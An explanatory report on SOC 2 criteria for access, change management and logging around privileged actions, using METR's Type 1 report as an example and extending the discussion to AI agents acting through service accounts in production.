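# SOC 2 controls on privileged actions and how they apply to AI agents in production

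## What is a SOC 2 report, and what is a privileged action?

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on how a service company controls the security of a system. If the company wishes, the opinion can also cover the system's availability, the integrity of its processing, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in it. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for the examination and the criteria that the accountant applies. The company being examined usually hosts software or data for other businesses. Those businesses cannot each inspect every supplier, so one accountant examines the supplier and many customers read the report.

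SOC 2 is easily confused with two related reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects as SOC 2 but omits the auditor's detailed tests and their results.

### Who writes it, who reads it, and what the opinion means

The company under examination, which the AICPA calls the service organization, commissions and pays for the examination, and its managers write much of the SOC 2 report. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Labor Department's website, lists the parts: management's description of the system, management's written assertion that the description and the controls meet the criteria, and the report of the accounting firm, or service auditor. The intended readers are customers, prospective customers, business partners, their accountants, and regulators, provided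 they know enough about the system to understand the report. The auditor restricts the report to those readers, and companies commonly share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives a professional opinion that a company's controls offer "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, that the company would keep its own service commitments and meet its own system requirements. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines commitments as the declarations that management makes to customers, generally in contracts, service level agreements or public statements. Two companies can therefore receive the same favourable opinion after promising their customers different things. Although many companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", no such certificate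 exists, and no authority checks companies against a fixed list.

The opinion comes in four kinds:

- In an unmodified opinion (often "unqualified" or "clean"), the auditor agrees with management's assertion in all material respects.
- In a qualified opinion, the auditor agrees except on a stated point, for example that the company had no working process for closing the accounts of people who had left.
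- In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds the faults so serious and widespread that the description or the controls fail as a whole.
- In a disclaimer, the auditor could not get enough evidence to form any opinion.

The words "in all material respects" allow for small failures, so even a clean opinion does not guarantee that every control worked every time. The opinion's reliability also depends on how carefully the firm that signs it did its work. Accountants have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that a push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity.

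### The five categories and the common criteria

The AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories. Security concerns protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage. Availability concerns whether people can reach and use the system, though the category sets no minimum level of performance. Processing integrity concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Confidentiality covers any information the company has designated as confidential, including trade secrets, while privacy covers only personal information.

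The company chooses which categories the examination will cover. The auditor always applies the common criteria, which are grouped into nine series, CC1 to CC9. These are the only criteria for security, and each of the other four categories adds its own. The first five series follow the 17 principles of a general internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). The AICPA added the other four to cover matters such as access and changes to systems.

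| Series | Subject | Criteria | What they concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC1 | Control environment | 5 | Integrity, board oversight, reporting lines, competence, accountability |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 | Getting reliable information to the people who need it, inside and outside |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 | Setting objectives and identifying risks, including fraud and change |
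| CC4 | Monitoring activities | 2 | Checking whether controls work and reporting those that do not |
| CC5 | Control activities | 3 | Choosing controls and putting them into policies and procedures |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 | Who and what can reach systems, data and buildings |
| CC7 | System operations | 5 | Detecting weaknesses and anomalies, handling incidents, recovering |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 | Authorising, testing, approving and making changes |
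| CC9 | Risk mitigation | 2 | Business disruption, and risks from vendors and partners |

Most of what follows about powerful actions in live systems turns on CC6, CC7 and CC8.

### Criteria, points of focus and controls

A criterion states a result that the company's controls have to achieve. For example, CC4.1 calls for evaluations that establish whether the parts of the company's internal control are present and functioning. The AICPA lists several points of focus under each criterion, which it describes as important characteristics of the criterion. One point of focus under CC4.1 mentions penetration testing (paying specialists to try to break in), along with independent certification and internal audit. The company chooses its own controls, which are the specific measures its people carry out, and the AICPA's text does not list them.

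A report from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of autonomous AI systems, shows how much freedom this leaves. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), management lists four controls under CC4.1: a yearly self-assessment of controls, a yearly risk assessment, a programme for reviewing suppliers, and continuous scans for vulnerabilities. None is a penetration test, yet the auditor concluded that METR had designed its controls suitably. Elsewhere in the report, METR does name penetration tests among its security commitments. SOC 2 does not require an annual penetration test, despite the common claim that it does. The test appears only in a point of focus, which does not use the word "annual".

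Once a category is in scope, the auditor normally applies every criterion in it. The narrow exception is a criterion that doesn't apply to the company, such as the privacy criterion on collection for a company that never collects personal information directly from people. Points of focus are not binding in this way. The AICPA says that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed", and management may adapt a point of focus to the company's circumstances or consider other characteristics instead.

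Even accounting firms sometimes confuse points of focus with requirements. After the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* said the revision would "introduce new control requirements". Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, points out that the update didn't change the criteria themselves. Baker Tilly, another firm, correctly says that the company and its auditor should ask whether the controls materially meet the criteria, and that the controls need not address every point of focus. Managers and auditors do use the points of focus when they judge whether a control is good enough, though, so a company that ignores an obviously relevant one should expect a question about it.

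A company has less freedom once it has written a control down. If management describes a quarterly review of access rights, as METR does, an auditor testing whether that control operated will look for a review every quarter, and a missed one is a deviation. The company set this stricter schedule itself. Under CC6.3, the criterion on granting and removing access, and its points of focus, the AICPA asks only for review "on a periodic basis".

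The current edition is the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). A proposed replacement is open for comment until 15 January 2027 and, if the AICPA approves it, would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA has also proposed updates to the separate criteria for management's description of the system (O'Bannon, November 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

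### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the description and on the design of the controls as of a single date. The design is suitable if the controls would achieve their purpose when people carry them out as described. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three months to a year. Unlike a Type 1 report, it also describes the auditor's tests and their results in detail.

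Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve each change to its production software. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor can establish that the rule exists and that the company has set up its systems to apply it. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether engineers followed the rule in practice. A customer who wants to know what happened in a live system therefore needs the Type 2 report.

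### When a supplier holds some of the controls

Most service companies rent computing from a cloud host and rely on the host's guards and locks to help protect their data. A supplier whose controls a company relies on in this way is called a subservice organization, and management can deal with it in the description in two ways.

Under the carve-out method, management names the supplier and the kinds of controls it expects there in its system description, but omits the supplier's actual controls, and the auditor does not examine them. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor examines those too. The carve-out method is the usual choice for hosting because the inclusive method needs the supplier's active cooperation, which a cloud host with very many customers is unlikely to give to each of them.

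When a SOC 2 report carves out a supplier, it lists complementary subservice organization controls, which are the measures the supplier must have in place for the service company's own controls to suffice. To check whether the supplier has them, a reader has to consult the supplier's own SOC 2 report. The service company's report may also list complementary user entity controls, which are the measures customers must have in place. Typically, one of these requires the customer to tell the service company when an employee with a login leaves. If the customer doesn't, the service company's control over old accounts cannot work, and the auditor's opinion does not cover the failure.

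### The parts of a real report

METR's published SOC 2 report is a short example, at 40 pages. It is a Type 1 report that covers only security. The first of its four sections is the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida. The second is management's one-page assertion, the third is management's description of the system, and the fourth lists the common criteria with METR's controls under each one. In a Type 2 report, the fourth section would also describe the auditor's tests of each control and their results.

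The report covers the Production Inspect Action Platform, on which METR runs automated evaluations of AI models in isolated environments. Management defined the system to include the platform's programming interface, the machines that run the evaluations, the data stores, a service that passes requests to AI models, a web viewer, and the supporting tools for deploying software, managing secrets and raising alerts. Developer sandboxes and non-production accounts are excluded, so Insight Assurance expressed no opinion about what METR's staff or their software do in them.

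The opinion speaks to the position on 1 August 2025. The auditor signed on 16 December 2025, four and a half months later, and in a note on changes after the examination date METR records that it had moved its main internal service from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. A reader in 2026 is thus looking at a photograph of a system that had already changed when the photographer handed over the print. (One sentence in the last section refers to controls "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which looks like a leftover from a Type 2 template. The opinion itself is clear about the single date.)

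Insight Assurance gave an unmodified opinion. It found METR's controls suitably designed to give reasonable assurance, provided that they operated effectively on that date and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform, applied the complementary controls METR assumed. METR carved AWS out of the audit, and the auditor states that it did not evaluate AWS's controls. AWS is solely responsible for criterion CC6.4, on physical access to facilities, and for the part of CC6.5 on destroying physical equipment. METR checks AWS by reviewing its SOC 2 report once a year.

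AWS is the only subservice organization in the document, although the platform connects to major AI providers and the software list includes OpenAI as an "AI tool". Management makes the initial decision about which suppliers to treat as subservice organizations and which as ordinary vendors, and it describes the controls it relies on only for subservice organizations. METR also states that its customers need no complementary controls of their own.

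### Privileged actions

"Privileged action" is an informal term used in security practice. The AICPA's glossary defines "authorization" and "unauthorized access", but not "privileged action". The closest match in the criteria is a point of focus under CC6.1 that includes "administrative authorities" among the things a company restricts access to. METR's corresponding control is more specific. It restricts administrative access to networks, databases, operating systems, applications and encryption keys, and the ability to move changes into production.

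Here the term means an action that ordinary users cannot take and that can change or expose a live system. Five examples:

- An engineer gives a colleague's account administrator rights over the company's cloud environment.
- A support specialist runs a command that corrects, or deletes, customer records directly in the production database.
- A developer deploys a new version of the software to the servers that customers are using.
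- An operator retrieves the key that decrypts stored customer data.
- An administrator switches off logging on a production server to free up disk space.

Retrieving a key changes nothing, but it counts as a privileged action because it can expose everything the key protects. Context also matters: deleting a table is routine in a developer's sandbox but can seriously disrupt the business in production. The term comes from practice rather than from the SOC 2 criteria, so each company has to decide which of its actions count, and an auditor will look for that decision in the company's policies and system description.

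### AI agents, tool calls and non-human identities

In all five examples a person takes the action, but increasingly an AI agent does. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools, without a person directing each step. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as a database query or a deployment command. The agent makes these requests through a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. Such identities existed long before agents, for example in nightly backup jobs.

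Suppose an agent maintains a production database, and at 2 a.m. a monitoring system warns that the disk is 90 per cent full. The agent makes a tool call to list the largest tables and finds that one holds several years of old session records. It makes a second call to delete the records more than 90 days old and a third to reclaim the space, then posts a summary for the engineers to read later. Listing the tables is fairly harmless, but the deletion is a privileged action, and the account the agent uses may well have the power to delete any table in the database.

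A scheduled script could have done the same clean-up, but an engineer would have written the table and the 90-day cut-off into it beforehand, and a colleague could have reviewed both before it ran. With the agent, the model chose the table and the cut-off during the night. The engineers had set only the agent's general task, the tools it could call and its account's permissions in advance.

The criteria can accommodate an agent's account. Under a point of focus for CC6.1, the company identifies and authenticates "persons, infrastructure, and software" before any of them reaches its information. The AICPA glossary defines authorization as the granting of access privileges "to a user, program, or process" by a person with the authority to grant them. An engineer with that authority can therefore authorize the agent's account much as she would a new colleague's. The definition does not cover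 a program granting privileges.

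## What do the criteria require before a privileged action is taken?

An engineer who deletes records from a live database needs both access, meaning an account that can delete them, and authorization for that particular deletion. The AICPA deals with access mainly in the CC6 series of criteria and with changes in CC8.1. People often confuse access with authorization, usually by treating someone's administrator rights as authorization for anything that person does with them.

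### Permission to hold access

CC6.1, the broadest of the access criteria, requires a company to protect its information assets with "logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures". Logical access means access through a computer, rather than physical entry to the server room. The AICPA doesn't specify a product, a type of login or a maximum number of administrators. How strong the protection must be depends on the company's own commitments. A company that has promised a hospital that only four named people can open patient records needs tighter controls than one that has promised "industry-standard security".

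The points of focus under CC6.1 are more concrete and include keeping an inventory of information assets, restricting access through software and rules, isolating unrelated parts of the network, and protecting encryption keys from creation to destruction. Under another point of focus, the company registers, authorises and documents a program before giving it its own credentials, and withdraws them when the program no longer needs access.

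The AICPA's 2022 revision widened the kinds of access that companies should consider. *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (EY, 2022) lists the accounts of employees, contractors, vendors and business partners, along with system and service accounts, which programs use. *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* (Baker Tilly) also describes a new point of focus, under which a company assesses how a new or significantly updated architecture affects security before putting it into use. For instance, a company replacing the gateway through which its administrators reach production would assess the new gateway first.

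CC6.2 requires a company to register and authorise new users before issuing them credentials, and to remove the credentials once it no longer authorises the access. According to a point of focus, the authorisation comes from the asset's owner or an authorised custodian, so the person responsible for the customer database would decide who gets an account on it. The AICPA sets no deadline for removing a leaver's credentials. It also does not specify how authorisation must be given, so a signed form, a ticket or an email could serve, provided the company can show that the right person agreed beforehand.

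CC6.3 covers what users may do once they are in the system. The company grants, changes and removes access according to roles, responsibilities or the design of the system, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs. For example, a support specialist who looks up orders needs to be able to read the orders table, but not to delete it. Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one can both make and approve the same change.

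"Giving consideration to" least privilege is a weaker requirement than "applying" it. A company can consider least privilege, decide that three engineers all need broad rights because they share the night shift, and still meet CC6.3 if its reasons and other controls are sound. A company that gave administrator rights to everyone in the sales department would have a hard time showing that it had considered least privilege. CC6.2 and CC6.3 also cover periodic reviews of existing access, and BDO identifies the CC6.3 point on those reviews as a notable update in *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* (2023).

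### When one person does everything

Segregation of duties also appears under CC5.1, the criterion on choosing controls that reduce risks to an acceptable level. Under one of its points of focus, which the AICPA took from the COSO framework, management separates incompatible duties and, where that isn't practical, develops "alternative control activities."

The exception matters most to small companies. Suppose a company has one database administrator, who writes and applies every change. Nobody else can judge the technical details, so a second signature beforehand would mean little. The company could instead send a record of each day's changes to the chief technology officer, who matches them against customer requests and asks about any that don't fit. This control is detective because it finds a bad change afterwards, whereas a required second approval is preventive. Another point of focus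 under CC5.1 mentions a balance of preventive and detective controls, and of manual and automated ones. SOC 2 therefore doesn't absolutely ban one person from making and approving a change.

The AICPA put more weight on segregation of duties in 2022. Baker Tilly lists it among the AICPA's clarifications on change management, and Wolf & Company describes the aim as ensuring that "no one can approve or test their own work". As a point of focus, this remains guidance, but a company with twenty engineers would struggle to explain why one of them can approve her own changes. Some companies will have to change how they work. Sensiba, an audit firm, observes that modern approaches to software development are sometimes designed without segregation of duties.

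### Permission to make a change

CC8.1 is the only criterion on change management. It requires the company to authorise, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures".

Under the points of focus, a company authorises a change before developing it and approves the change before implementing it. For example, a product manager authorises work when she agrees that customers should be able to store a second address. Two weeks later, a senior engineer reviews the finished code and test results and approves the release. For a one-line correction, the same person may make both decisions within five minutes.

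The AICPA leaves open who approves, how many people must agree, what tests they need to see and where they record the decision. Nor does the wording of CC8.1 rule out approving a class of routine changes in advance, such as restarting a stuck server. The company would have to define the class clearly enough for someone to check that a given change belonged to it. (That freedom becomes important with agents, which can make many small changes in an hour.)

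In 2022, the AICPA added two points of focus on managing changes. The first, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-14 Manages Patch Changes*, is that the company has a process to "identify, evaluate, test, approve, and implement patches in a timely manner". The AICPA doesn't specify how many days count as timely. The second, EY explains, concerns system resilience and applies only if the report covers availability.

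An engineer may have access or approval without the other. If she has an approved ticket but no account that can carry it out, she is stuck until someone gives her access. The more dangerous case is an engineer with a powerful account and no approved ticket. Her access lets her make the change anyway, so the company depends on her following the change process or on a technical block that prevents her from bypassing it.

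### Which permission does a manual database query need?

Engineers often work on a production database by typing queries, which are short instructions to find or alter records. A query that only reads records needs only access, even though it can expose every customer's details. CC8.1 doesn't require the company to approve it because it doesn't change anything.

It is harder to tell whether CC8.1 covers a query that alters records. The criterion lists "data" as one of four things it covers, so its plain wording includes a correction that an engineer types by hand. But customers and staff also alter data all day through the application, by placing orders or updating addresses, and no company raises a change ticket for each one. The company therefore has to decide which data changes to treat as changes under CC8.1. A sensible rule is to include those made outside the application, because they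 may bypass its checks, such as whether a price is positive or an order belongs to a real customer.

Companies differ on what counts as a change. GitLab's *Change Management Policy*, published in the software company's staff handbook, defines changes as modifications to the production environment, including supporting infrastructure and key corporate systems. Its examples include new configurations, patches, modifications to data schemas (the structure of the tables) and the creation of new access or roles. It does not list corrections to individual records, but GitLab says the list is incomplete. Because GitLab counts new access as a change, creating it is a privileged action that requires both permissions.

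| Privileged action | Access (CC6) | Change (CC8.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading customer records with a query | An account that can read the table | Nothing changes |
| Correcting customer records by hand | An account that can write to the table | A change on the wording of CC8.1, but companies' definitions vary |
| Altering the structure of a table | Rights over the table's structure | A change |
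| Deploying new software | The power to deploy to production | A change |
| Retrieving a decryption key | Access to the key | Nothing changes |
| Making a colleague an administrator | Rights to grant access, plus authorisation of the colleague's new access | A change if the company defines it as one, as GitLab does |
| Switching off logging on a server | Administrator rights on the server | A change to the server's configuration |

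If a company leaves manual corrections out of its change process, it has to rely on access controls alone to manage the risk. It would then need to let very few people write to the database, and its auditor could fairly ask which control covers "data" in CC8.1.

### The usual controls on a human administrator

Suppose an engineer has just moved from the billing team to the database team, and her first task is to correct 300 orders entered in the production database at the wrong price. In a company with mature controls, she would go through most of the following steps.

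She begins by requesting access to the database, stating the role she needs and why. The database's owner approves the request, and an administrator sets up the account. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting*, a summary of the firm's 2025 conference on these reports, lists common faults in this step. Administrators copy an existing colleague's account, including rights the newcomer doesn't need. Approvers agree to requests without understanding what a role permits. People who change jobs inside the company keep their old access, so our engineer might still be able to issue refunds in billing. When someone transfers, some companies cut their access back to email and other basics and make them request everything else again.

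EY's staff also surveyed more than 2,000 SOC reports that supported customers' financial audits in 2024 and 2025, and found that 40 per cent of the deviations in SOC 2 reports related to logical access. This is a share of the deviations auditors found, so it doesn't measure how often access controls fail, but it suggests that access is a good place to look for problems.

When the engineer logs in, she gives her password and then a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone or a touch on a hardware key. This is called multi-factor authentication (MFA), and it keeps out a thief who has only her password.

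Her everyday account can read the orders but can't alter them. To make the correction, she asks for temporary elevation, extra rights that lapse after a fixed time, perhaps an hour. Companies often manage this with a vault, a program that holds powerful credentials and lends them out on request. Speakers at EY's conference recommended granting access as needed, and said the lack of this practice is one reason users hold more privileges than they need. Temporary elevation applies least privilege to time as well as scope, so someone who takes over the engineer's account outside that window can't use it to change a price.

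Elevation lets her alter records, but she still needs approval for the correction itself. She opens a change ticket and attaches the exact query, the number of rows she expects it to change and the steps for undoing it. Suppose a colleague reads the query, tries it on a copy of the data and notices that it would also change 40 orders the company has already refunded. She fixes the query, the colleague approves it, and she runs it. Companies often require more for riskier changes. Alteryx's *Cloud Deployment*, a page about the software company's release process, mentions independent reviewers as final approvers, with further tests and approvals for high-risk changes.

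Emergencies need a different process, because waiting for a reviewer to approve a database repair at 3 a.m. could leave customers without service for several hours. Many companies keep an emergency account for this purpose, often called a "break-glass" account. Using it sends an alert to other staff. The engineer repairs the fault and records what she did, and a colleague reviews the work the next day. Without that review, engineers could routinely use the account to bypass both permissions.

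One of the points of focus under CC8.1 describes a process for authorising, designing, testing, approving and implementing emergency changes. The company can use a faster process for these, but it still has to decide who can approve them outside working hours. Emergency accounts and reviews after the change are common practice, but the point of focus does not mention them.

### METR's access and change controls

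At METR, which has about 30 staff, the Operations team and system administrator grant access according to each employee's role. METR divides access into admin, user, no-access, SysAdmin and BillingAdmin roles. When someone leaves, Operations removes their access to all in-scope systems within three days. Employees can reach production remotely only over an approved encrypted connection, and they log in to the production network with a unique username and password or an SSH key.

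For changes, METR's engineers use GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, together with OpenTofu, a tool that lets them describe servers and networks in text files. An engineer who wants to alter the infrastructure edits the files, and the change then goes through these steps:

1. The engineer documents the change request.
2. Staff test the change in an environment separate from production and keep the results with the request.
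3. Management, or someone to whom management has delegated the authority, approves the change. The approver has to be someone other than the person making it.
4. The system deploys the approved change automatically, and the version history keeps a permanent record of it.

Automatic deployment links the two permissions, because an engineer who uses it doesn't have to type commands on a production server and so has less need for a powerful account of her own. METR also puts patches through its change process and sets its own deadlines of three days from identification for critical security patches and seven days for the rest.

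METR's list of controls is less detailed in places than the procedures it describes. Its system description states that approvers must be separate from the people making changes, but the matching control under CC8.1 requires only that changes be authorised, documented, tested, reviewed and approved before they reach production. Under CC5.1, METR lists a policy on roles and responsibilities, a yearly review of its policies, a yearly self-assessment and a risk management programme, but does not mention segregation of duties. No control covers temporary elevation or an emergency account. METR mentions emergency changes only briefly, as something its development method governs.

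METR's main change control covers "software and infrastructure components", while CC8.1 also covers data and procedures. If a METR engineer corrected database records by hand, the change control's wording would not clearly cover the correction. The control that most clearly applied would be the one restricting administrative access to authorised people.

Insight Assurance's clean opinion on METR is still consistent with the criteria, which include segregation of duties only as something to consider and don't mention temporary elevation. METR's engineers may well use practices that management chose not to list, so a customer who cares about any of them would have to ask.

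### Does SOC 2 require approval for privileged commands?

Under CC6.2 and CC6.3, a company authorises users and their access, and under CC8.1 it authorises and approves changes. None of the criteria mentions commands, though people often claim that SOC 2 requires an approval workflow that holds each privileged command until a second person releases it.

Commands and changes don't match one to one. Moving a database to a larger server is one change that may take an engineer 50 commands, and a single approved ticket can cover them all. An engineer investigating a slow page may also run 50 commands that only read data, and CC8.1 doesn't apply to any of them.

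The claim is closest to true at a company whose administrators change production by typing commands directly into it, without automated deployment. There the command is more or less the change, so someone has to approve it in some way. A ticket containing the query would be enough, as in the example of the 300 orders, and a very small team might rely on a later check instead. A company may have good reasons to buy software that holds commands for approval, especially commands that could delete a whole database. But once management lists that approval as a control, the auditor will test whether people actually gave it.

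### Does SOC 2 require multi-factor login?

This claim has better evidence but still goes too far, because no criterion mentions multi-factor login. The closest older wording is a point of focus under CC6.6, the criterion on threats from outside the system. That point of focus calls for "additional authentication information or credentials" when someone connects from outside the system's boundaries. A code from a phone would satisfy that, and a separate key for the company's private network might too. Drata, which sells compliance software, reports that the 2022 points of focus give multi-factor login as an example of how to handle the risks of modern technology.

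CC6.2 deals with registering and authorising users and removing their credentials. It doesn't specify how users must log in. Some writers on SOC 2 attribute much more to it. For example, SOC2Auditors, a website on the subject, repeats another firm's statement that CC6.2 emphasises "multi-factor verification with biometric and token-based checks", none of which the criterion mentions.

The AICPA's criteria have no equivalent to IA-2(1), a control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls whose title includes "Multifactor Authentication to Privileged Accounts". Tarleton State University's *IA-2(1): Identification and Authentication (Organizational Users)*, which sets out how the university applies that control, requires multi-factor login for any resource that stores or processes confidential data.

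METR's report shows how loosely a company can word a login control. The control requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys". Under a literal reading, an administrator could comply without using a second factor, though METR's staff may use one every day. Insight Assurance accepted the design of METR's controls as a whole.

An auditor will probably challenge a company that lets administrators into production from the open internet with only a password. Attackers often steal passwords, and CC6.1 requires the company to show that its protection is good enough to meet its commitments. That is much harder to show if the company has promised customers multi-factor login in a contract.

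## What do the criteria require by way of logging and review?

A log is a running record that a computer system keeps of events such as logins, queries and errors. None of the common criteria expressly requires a company to keep one. In the 2020 text, the word "logging" appears only in a point of focus under CC7.2, where the AICPA lists "logging of unusual system activities" among the things that detection procedures "may include". Companies and auditors infer the duty to log from several criteria that a company could hardly meet without records.

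### Where the duty to log comes from

CC7.2 is the strongest basis for logging and review. It requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and to analyse those anomalies to decide whether they are security events. One of its points of focus is designing detection measures to find, among other things, "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel" and the use of stolen credentials. To notice that an administrator did something unusual, the company needs some way of observing what she did.

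CC7.3 and CC7.4 make it hard to defend monitoring administrators live without storing logs, even if that is possible in theory. Under CC7.3, the company evaluates each security event to determine whether it is a security incident, the AICPA's term for an event that caused, or could have caused, a failure to meet the company's objectives. Under CC7.4, the company follows a defined programme to understand, contain, remedy and communicate the incident. If an alert at 3 a.m. warns that someone is exporting customer records, staff need to know by morning which account did it, which records left and how the person got in. They can't work that out without stored logs.

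CC7.1 provides weaker support for logging. It requires procedures for detecting configuration changes that introduce new vulnerabilities, and for detecting susceptibility to newly discovered ones. For example, an engineer might open a database to the internet for a test and forget to close it. A nightly comparison with the company's standard configuration would detect the change without a log, but wouldn't show who made it.

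The remaining requirements come from two more general criteria. CC2.1 requires the company to obtain or generate, and use, "relevant, quality information" to support its internal control. An AICPA point of focus describes such information as timely, current, accurate, complete, accessible, protected, verifiable and retained. This applies to any information that controls depend on, including logs. EY notes that the 2022 revision added guidance on whether such information is complete and accurate. CC4.1, on evaluating whether controls work, also depends on records, because a manager can't check whether engineers followed the approval process without knowing what they changed.

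Together these criteria make a strong case for keeping some record of privileged actions. They settle much less about what the record contains.

### Format, retention and review intervals

The AICPA doesn't prescribe a log format, a retention period or a review interval in the common criteria. It describes timing with the words "periodic" and "timely". The CC2.1 point of focus mentions retention without specifying a number of days, and under CC4.1 management varies the scope and frequency of separate evaluations according to risk. The text therefore doesn't support claims that SOC 2 requires a year of logs or a quarterly access review.

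Those figures come from the companies themselves. Besides its quarterly access review, METR commits to reviewing firewall rules and testing its incident response plan at least once a year. It also keeps logs for at least a year, with at least three months readily available. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, has the same two minimums. METR states its minimums in a passage about its anti-malware tools, so it is unclear whether they apply to its logs of administrators' actions.

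The auditor tests reviews against the schedule management has described, so a company that promises monthly reviews and carries out ten in a year has two deviations, while one that promises quarterly reviews and carries out four has none. A point of focus under CC5.3, the criterion on policies and procedures, likewise describes staff performing controls on the schedule that the company's own policies define. A company that has promised a bank two years of logs also breaks that commitment if it keeps them for only one year, even if its internal policy allows that.

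A company choosing a retention period should also allow for the time an audit takes. Suppose a Type 2 report covers January to December, and the following February the auditor asks for the record of a change made on 10 January. A company that deletes entries after 12 months would no longer have that record, so 15 months would be a safer choice.

### What a useful record contains

The engineer with the 300 wrongly priced orders first wrote a query that would also have changed 40 refunded orders. A reviewer checking her work later needs six pieces of information.

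| Item | Example | What a reviewer can check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The engineer's own name, plus the powerful account she borrowed | Who was responsible |
| Time | 14:32:07, during her hour of extra rights | Whether she still had permission |
| Target | The orders table in the production database | Whether she worked in the right place |
| Command | The exact query | Whether it matches the query her colleague approved |
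| Result | Succeeded, 300 rows changed | Whether it had the expected effect |
| Authorising reference | The number of the change ticket | Whether anyone had approved it |

If the result were 340 rows, the reviewer would know that the engineer had probably run the faulty version. The reviewer could not learn this from a log with only her name and the time.

It is often hard to record who ran a command. When several engineers borrow the same administrator account from a vault, the database may record only the account's name. The company then has to match the time of the query against the vault's record of who had borrowed the account, which works only if the two systems' clocks are synchronized. Queries can also contain customers' names or even passwords, so a company that records commands in full has to restrict who can read the log.

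The AICPA lists none of these six items. NIST's catalogue of controls comes closer. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* matches CC2.1 with several NIST controls, including AU-02 on choosing which events to log, AU-03 on the content of records and AU-06 on reviewing them. AU-03 calls for records that show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved, but it doesn't mention a ticket number. The match is Open Security Architecture's own judgement, and a company can meet CC2.1 without adopting NIST's controls.

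METR's description lists four fields in the logs it keeps in Datadog, a monitoring service: source address, destination address, username and timestamp. A reviewer could use these to tell that an engineer connected to a database server at 14:32, but not which query she ran or how many rows it changed. METR's version history also preserves each change that goes through the normal deployment process, and METR describes its platform as having "full audit logging" without listing what that includes. The main uncertainty is what METR records when someone acts by hand, outside the deployment process.

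The same six items are useful when an AI agent takes the action, though the company also has to decide how much of the agent's tool calls and reasoning to keep.

### Protecting the log from administrators

An administrator with full control of a server can usually edit or delete the log files stored on it. If she makes a serious mistake or steals something, she can remove the evidence. An outsider who steals her password can do the same. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a log that the people under review can change.

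The usual solution is to send a copy of each log entry, within seconds, to a separate system that the server's administrators don't control. Some companies also use storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry before a set date. A small company may find this separation difficult because the same two people may run everything, but it could give the power to delete logs to a manager who has no access to production.

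An administrator may also switch logging off before she acts. The server then can't record what she does, so the separate system needs to alert the company when entries stop arriving. CC7.1 fits this case because turning off a log is a configuration change that makes it easier to attack the system unnoticed. One of the criterion's points of focus describes tools that alert staff to unauthorised changes in critical configuration files.

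The AICPA supports all this only in general terms, through the words "protected" and "verifiable" under CC2.1. METR sends log entries off its own servers to Datadog, which helps, but its report does not state who at METR can delete or alter them there. METR does prevent ordinary users from disabling its anti-malware software, but that is a different safeguard.

### Reviewing who has access

In a periodic access review, someone lists the accounts on a system and their rights, and the person responsible for the system decides which to keep, reduce or remove.

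The review is good at finding rights that are no longer needed, such as those of a contractor who left in May, or an engineer's ability to issue refunds after moving from billing to databases. It should also cover accounts that belong to programs. A company working from a checklist older than the 2022 revision could easily leave these accounts out, because the 2020 points of focus under CC6.2 and CC6.3 refer to "inappropriate individuals".

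The review doesn't show how anyone used their access. An engineer who needs her database account but misuses it every day will pass every review. The review can also miss short-lived access. If someone receives administrator rights on 5 January and loses them on 20 March, a list produced at the end of each quarter won't show those rights. A manager who has to approve 400 lines of technical role names by Friday may also approve them all without reading them.

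METR's quarterly review covers all the systems in the scope of its report, and METR tracks the required changes until someone has made them, since identifying an old account achieves little unless someone closes it. The review can also catch accounts missed under METR's three-day deadline for removing leavers' access. If Operations forgets one, it could stay open for about three months before the next review. The report is Type 1, so it doesn't show whether any particular quarter's review took place.

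### Reviewing what administrators did

In an activity review, someone other than the administrator checks the record of the administrator's privileged actions to see whether each had a legitimate reason. The simplest method is to match actions against change tickets. Software can do most of the matching, and a person can then read the actions without a ticket and perhaps a sample of the rest.

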